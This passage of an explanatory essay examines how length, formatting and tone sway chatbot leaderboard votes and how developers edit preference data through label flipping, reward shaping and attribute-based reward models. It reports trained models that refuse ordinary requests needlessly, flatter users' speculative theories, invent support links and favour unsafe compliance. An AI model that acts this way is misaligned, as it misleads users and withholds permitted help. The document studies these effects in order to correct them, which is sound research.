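Scale AI found similar preferences among its own users, more than half of whom had an advanced or professional degree. Responses that were 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. When Scale AI controlled for length, Markdown and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. o3 had ranked low partly because Scale AI used raw outputs without asking models to format them,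 and o3 often answered without Markdown under that setup.

### Controlling for tone

Controlling for four style features leaves many others uncontrolled. In April 2025, Arena observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and tested whether this helped them on the leaderboard. It added each response's emoji count and tone to the regression. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash rated the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

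Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With the new controls, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Maverick's drop supports the view that its style had helped it, although Arena's analysis can't rule out that more positive responses were also better in other ways.

Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this reflects requests such as "Roast me", which ask for insults. Controlling for tone with the same weight on every prompt doesn't separate a tone the user asked for from one the model added.

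### Arena's current practice

Arena's rankings still use style control, according to its FAQ. The FAQ does not mention sentiment control, which Arena had planned to add to every category. The company, then known as LMArena, published its ranking code as the Arena-Rank package and said it powered all of its leaderboards.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company stopped applying style control by default when ranking search models, because style affected votes differently in search. A length weight estimated from ordinary chat might therefore be wrong for cited answers to research questions.

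In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two random models. Voters in these battles favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. In May 2026, Arena added a term to the formula to control for each bias. These corrections are easier to justify than a correction for length, since length can affect the quality of a response but its position on the screen doesn't.

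Arena's leaderboard rules also address the Maverick problem. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026) limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### Should a leaderboard remove length and formatting?

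Whether a score should be corrected for length and formatting depends on what the score is for. LMSYS wants it to reflect a model's ability, and gives the example of a model with accurate but terse answers losing to one with weaker answers and attractive formatting. A developer who calls a model through a program may never display the formatting, and would do better to choose the accurate model. Scale AI also wants to measure "core model capabilities", but it describes its leaderboard as a reflection of human preferences in natural chats. People choosing a chatbot for everyday use may reasonably prefer headings and fuller explanations, so the uncorrected ranking could be a better guide for them.

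The length correction may also penalise models for being thorough. The model scores already account for any constant difference in length between two models, so the regression has to estimate the weight for length from battles in which that difference is larger or smaller than usual. If models write more when they know more about a question, the weight will include some of the value of knowledge, and the correction applies that weight to the whole leaderboard. LMSYS acknowledges a similar problem, since a response that shows its reasoning step by step may be both longer and more accurate.

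Scale AI's results for loading time show how hard this is to resolve from votes alone. Users tended to choose the response that took longer to load, though presumably few wanted to wait. Scale AI suggests they may have associated the delay with careful thought, but doesn't rule out that the slower responses were better in ways it didn't measure. When it controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second to seventh. That version might have deserved its higher rank, because Claude models with extended reasoning beat their counterparts without it on difficult prompts, though not on easier ones.

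To find out what causes the votes, a platform could delay some responses at random, or show the same text with formatting to some voters and without it to others. Any difference in votes would then come from the delay or the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Testing length would require at least two versions of the longer answer, one with padding and one with useful detail. A correction for length makes sense if voters reward the padding as much as the detail, but if they reward only the detail, the correction removes something they value.

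If researchers showed that formatting wins votes, they would still have to find out whether it helps readers before they could tell whether it is a bias. They could test, for example, whether readers find and remember the right answer more easily. To study length, they could show voters the Hundred Years' War pair, record their choices, and then point out that the longer response, A, has the wrong dates. Voters who switch to B had wanted a correct answer and mistaken A for it. Those who stay with A may value the background it gives.

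Two studies come close to such tests. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowdworkers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws, and found a worrying bias in how they rated factual errors. Because the flaws were known, the researchers didn't have to infer from the votes which answer was better. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares the preferences of AI judges with more concrete measures of alignment and finds no correlation. This is a reason to doubt that a high score from an AI judge reflects broader progress, but it doesn't show that human voters are wrong to like well-formatted answers.

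What users do after reading a response is another kind of evidence. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked models on longer tasks by signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or try again. A user who downloads a file has probably found it useful, whatever its style. But these signals can mislead too. Until September 2026, Arena's score for how well a model responds to correction counted only whether the model fixed mistakes that users pointed out, so a model got more chances to score by making more mistakes and earned no credit for getting the task right the first time.

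## Changing what the data rewards

A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a dataset can change the labels, the reward model that learns from them, or which responses the judges compare. Researchers have tried all three methods, which differ in how precise they are and in who decides the new weights.

### Flipping labels

The most direct method is to swap the labels, which Movva and colleagues tried on Arena votes after their autoencoder showed that voters strongly disliked refusals. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the refusal feature applied and switched the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the top pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, as a reward model on the original and the edited votes, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

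With the original votes, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right. Guessing would score 25%, so training on those votes had made it prefer unsafe responses. With 1,000 votes flipped, it got 46.2% right. Its accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

Flipping is a strong edit because each flip removes a loss for refusals and adds a win. If we ignore length, refusals win about 34.5% of the Arena pairs in which the feature is active. Out of every 100 such pairs, a developer could bring the weight to zero by flipping about 16 of the pairs that refusals lost or by deleting 31 of those pairs. Deletion needs twice as many pairs but avoids recording preferences that no voter expressed.

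The edited reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. It is also small, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant, as the experiments on sycophancy showed. The edit could also lead to needless refusals. A rise in safety accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a reward model that favoured every refusal would do well wherever refusing is right. The feature also covers some warnings and partial answers, and flipping labels further down the list would probably reverse more votes against those.

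Movva and colleagues also recalculated Arena's rankings with the 1,000 flipped labels. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The newer, higher-ranked models tended to lose the most, which suggests they refuse less often.

These shifts are large for so few flips. To gain 50 points, a model needs about seven extra wins in every 100 battles against an equal model, and each flip changes the records of only two models. By our estimate, 1,000 flips could move 16 models that far only if each had been in roughly 2,000 battles or fewer. On a leaderboard with more votes per model, the same number of flips would shift the ratings much less.

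### Inspecting a dataset before training on it

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) measured needless refusals directly in trained assistants. They wanted to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset, and then to block or strengthen parts of that learning. They studied Dolci, an open dataset made for the Olmo models.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but trained them on a language model's internal activations instead of text embeddings. They grouped features that tend to occur together and searched the dataset in two ways. One search starts from a type of prompt and looks for the response features that labels favour there. The other starts from a response feature and looks for the parts of the dataset where labels favour it. Starting from the prompt helps separate data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing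 ordinary requests for advice.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. Predictions from the response-feature search explained about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, and those from the prompt search explained 58%. The prompt search figure may be lower because many prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these results don't show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of requests.

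The searches also found labels that favoured compliance with unsafe requests, and DPO did make the model less safe. Other labels favoured flattering replies to people with speculative physics theories, or links to support resources on sensitive topics. The researchers checked the links that the trained model produced, and almost all were invented.

They compared four ways to stop a model learning an attribute:

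- **Data filtering** removes examples, or words within them, in which the attribute explains the choice.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction during training that asks for the attribute. The model can then attribute it to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
- **Activation steering** pushes the model's internal activations towards the attribute during training, so that the model has less need to learn it.
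- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the attribute from the reward.

Reward shaping is the easiest to relate to attribute weights. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly a response shows the attribute, the new reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

In DPO, which has no separate reward model, a developer can get the same effect by adding the attribute to the prediction of each label:

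$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \lambda\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose again that the longer response wins 60% of the time, which gives length a weight of 0.41. If $s$ is length and $\lambda$ is 0.41, the added term already predicts those wins, so training doesn't push the model to prefer longer responses. With $\lambda$ at 1, the model would learn a weight of −0.59 for length and prefer shorter responses. Unlike filtering, which can only remove evidence for a preference, reward shaping can create a preference that the labels don't support.

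In a first test, the researchers planted unwanted traits in about 5% of the training prompts. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins, and the resulting model mentioned them in half its answers to benchmark questions. The interventions greatly reduced the planted traits, though removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

The test on refusals, which used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, was harder because the labels were real. Before DPO, the models refused more harmful requests than they did afterward, but also more harmless ones, so simply undoing DPO's effect would have brought back needless refusals. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing needless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

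Attributes that occur together were difficult to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually produced fewer tables and emojis too. Scores from autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects but reduced formatting less overall.

Some behaviours persisted because the preference labels were not their main source. The researchers filtered out pairs with questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They found many more such examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. The model was also sycophantic before DPO. Stronger reward shaping only returned it to about that level and eventually lowered its benchmark scores. By contrast, the researchers could make a model much more playful, though its other abilities declined somewhat.

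### Reward models built from named attributes

After each of these edits, the developer still has to find out what the model has learned. A reward model built from named attributes has weights the developer can read from the start. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses 13 attributes, including factuality, readability, enough detail and bias. A language model scores each response on every attribute separately, and a logistic regression on human labels sets the weights. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, the same kind of formula other researchers use to explain choices. With response length as an added input, the reward model learns 14 weights, whereas an ordinary one learns millions or billions.

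Go and colleagues expected this simplicity to make the reward harder to exploit. They trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of 10,000 labels, used one model in each pair to pick the best of up to 256 responses, and compared the two models' scores. The scores stayed much closer together for compositional models than for ordinary ones, partly because both compositional models used the same attribute scores and would share any mistakes in them. In a more informative test, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the truth and trained new ones on the preferences it produced. As they selected from more responses, the compositional models drifted from that standard later and less than the ordinary one did.

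They then had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses, and asked Claude 2 to compare the pick with a random response from the same 16. With HH-RLHF labels, the compositional model's pick won 74.2% of the time and the ordinary model's 58.8%, although both were based on the same small language model. With Reddit labels, they won 58.0% and 56.4% of the time, a gap well within the margin of error. Using GPT-3.5 to score the attributes raised the compositional model's win rate to 81.0% with HH-RLHF labels and 67.2% with Reddit labels, so the results depend heavily on the scorer. They also come from an AI judge and may not match what people would choose.

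In this design, the developer chooses the attributes and the annotators' labels determine the weights. ArmoRM, a multi-attribute reward model, also scores attributes separately before combining them. When the weights are separate from the scores, a developer can overrule the labels by changing a weight.

In the Hundred Years' War pair, the partly invented human weights from earlier gave the long, wrong answer a 49% chance of being preferred. Zeroing the weight for admitting limits reduces that to 44%, and also zeroing the weight for length reduces it to 37%. Neither change helps if the scorer doesn't have the date the war ended.

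Leaving an attribute off the list is a less reliable way to remove its influence. The 13 attributes don't include agreement with the user, but agreeable responses would still earn a higher reward if the scorer rated them as more helpful.

### Letting people correct their own weights

The person whose preferences a model learns could also change the weights. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that describes in plain language what it has inferred about a person and lets them correct it. A language model first suggests reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named attributes, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films. The system links each attribute to a direction in a text embedding so it can score new options.

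In two experiments with about 450 people each, participants made 20 choices, either between actions in a moral dilemma or between films. After each choice, some of them saw three guesses, for instance that they love emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each guess, and another could move it along a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system then found the weights $\theta$ that minimise

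$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(\text{choice}_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the weights fit the choices. The second pulls every weight towards zero, much like the prior that Li and colleagues used. The third pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, a profile calculated from the person's corrections.

The table shows how much each step improved predictions of choices that the system had not trained on, in percentage points.

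| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named attributes instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the kept and removed guesses | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the ratings on five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Naming the attributes helped more than the corrections did. Keeping or removing guesses about films produced no improvement, yet participants who did this clearly preferred the profile that included their feedback, perhaps because they had helped write it. So a developer can't use people's satisfaction with an edited profile as evidence that the profile is more accurate.

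The corrections helped most after only a few choices, which is encouraging for personalisation, where data about each person is scarce. In the PRISM survey, by contrast, general priorities such as "safe" did little to predict ratings. The corrections were comments on specific guesses about a choice the person had just made.

Wojtowicz and colleagues derived 15 attributes for AI responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but didn't ask participants to correct guesses about what they liked in those responses. The attributes captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines, and they overlapped more. Someone who removed the guess "you like depth" might therefore find that the system still favoured depth through a related attribute.

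### Changing which responses the judges compare

A developer can also change an attribute weight without touching a label or a reward model. Take the earlier judge who ignored length and chose the more accurate response 80% of the time, but seemed to like long responses because they were usually the accurate ones. If the developer selects pairs so that the longer response is more accurate in only half of them, it wins

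$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50\%$$

and length gets a weight of zero. Every label is still the judge's own. The difficulty is that the developer needs to know which responses are accurate, at least in enough pairs to balance them.

Movva and colleagues suggest sampling responses to guard against unwanted associations. For example, a developer could add pairs about low-emission travel, where sustainability is relevant, to keep a reward model from penalising every mention of it.

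The mix of responses matters even more in online training, where a model repeatedly generates new responses, receives labels for them and trains on the result. If the labels slightly favour detail, the next round of responses contains more detail, and the preference can build up. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to keep the original mix of attributes throughout:

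1. GPT-4o reads 10,000 labelled pairs and infers which attributes probably decided each choice. It picks one of five options in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness.
2. A classifier learns to predict suitable attributes for a new prompt.
3. An algorithm adjusts the predictions as little as possible so that, across all new prompts, each attribute is as common as it was in the original pairs.
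4. GPT-4o turns the attributes for each prompt into two system messages, and the model writes one response under each.
5. The model's own DPO reward labels the pair, and the model trains on it.

The table compares this method with two others after four rounds. SPA is the online training method that Kim and colleagues built on, and Iterative DPO uses a separate reward model to label the pairs.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 score, length-controlled | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
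|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.58% | 901 | 6.34 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| SPA | 14.23% | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| Preference Feature Preservation | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The new method scored slightly higher with responses half as long as SPA's. The model's internal reward correctly ranked 73% of a set of human choices about harmlessness, up from 47%, and 81% of a similar set about honesty, up from 63%. Both percentages fell with the other two methods. These tests measure how the model ranks existing responses, so they don't show directly that its own answers became safer or more honest.

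Keeping the original mix can't account for all of the improvement. The adjustment in step 3 raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.52% to 15.24%, but when it was used with only one system message per prompt, the score was 10.79%, below both rival methods. Much of the gain therefore came from comparing responses written under two different system messages and from making those messages more alike in each round.

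The original pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings GPT-4 produced. GPT-4o then guessed the reasons behind those ratings, so the original mix was not really human either. The method preserves that mix, so if the first labels rarely reward admissions of ignorance, later rounds will rarely reward them too.

### Whose choices the edited data records

One objection to relabelling is that it replaces the annotators' choices with the developer's. An Arena user who asks for a lurid story and votes for the response that provides one clearly prefers that response. Flipping the label records the opposite preference, and anyone who later trains on the data may mistake it for a human vote. A developer could use the same technique to reverse votes on political questions or votes against its own models.

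Leaving the labels alone is also a choice, because the annotators' instructions have already shaped them. A developer who trains on unedited Arena votes has chosen to let the person who types a request determine whether a model complies, even when the answer could harm other people who had no vote.

By this reply, the developer is responsible for unedited data too, but that doesn't justify any particular edit. The case for flipping labels is strong when answering a request would help someone hurt a third party, and much weaker when the request is for fiction that harms nobody. The anti-refusal feature doesn't distinguish between these cases. In Coyne's terms, flipping a label corrects a mistake if annotators are an extension of the developer, but overrules the annotators if they have authority.

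Developers can make such decisions easier to contest. Reward shaping leaves each vote as the annotator cast it and puts the developer's preference in a separate term, whose size, $\lambda$, the developer can publish. Someone who thinks a model refuses too much can then argue about $\lambda$ without working out which labels changed. A leaderboard can likewise show its original and safety-adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can decide how many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 112 extra points to count.
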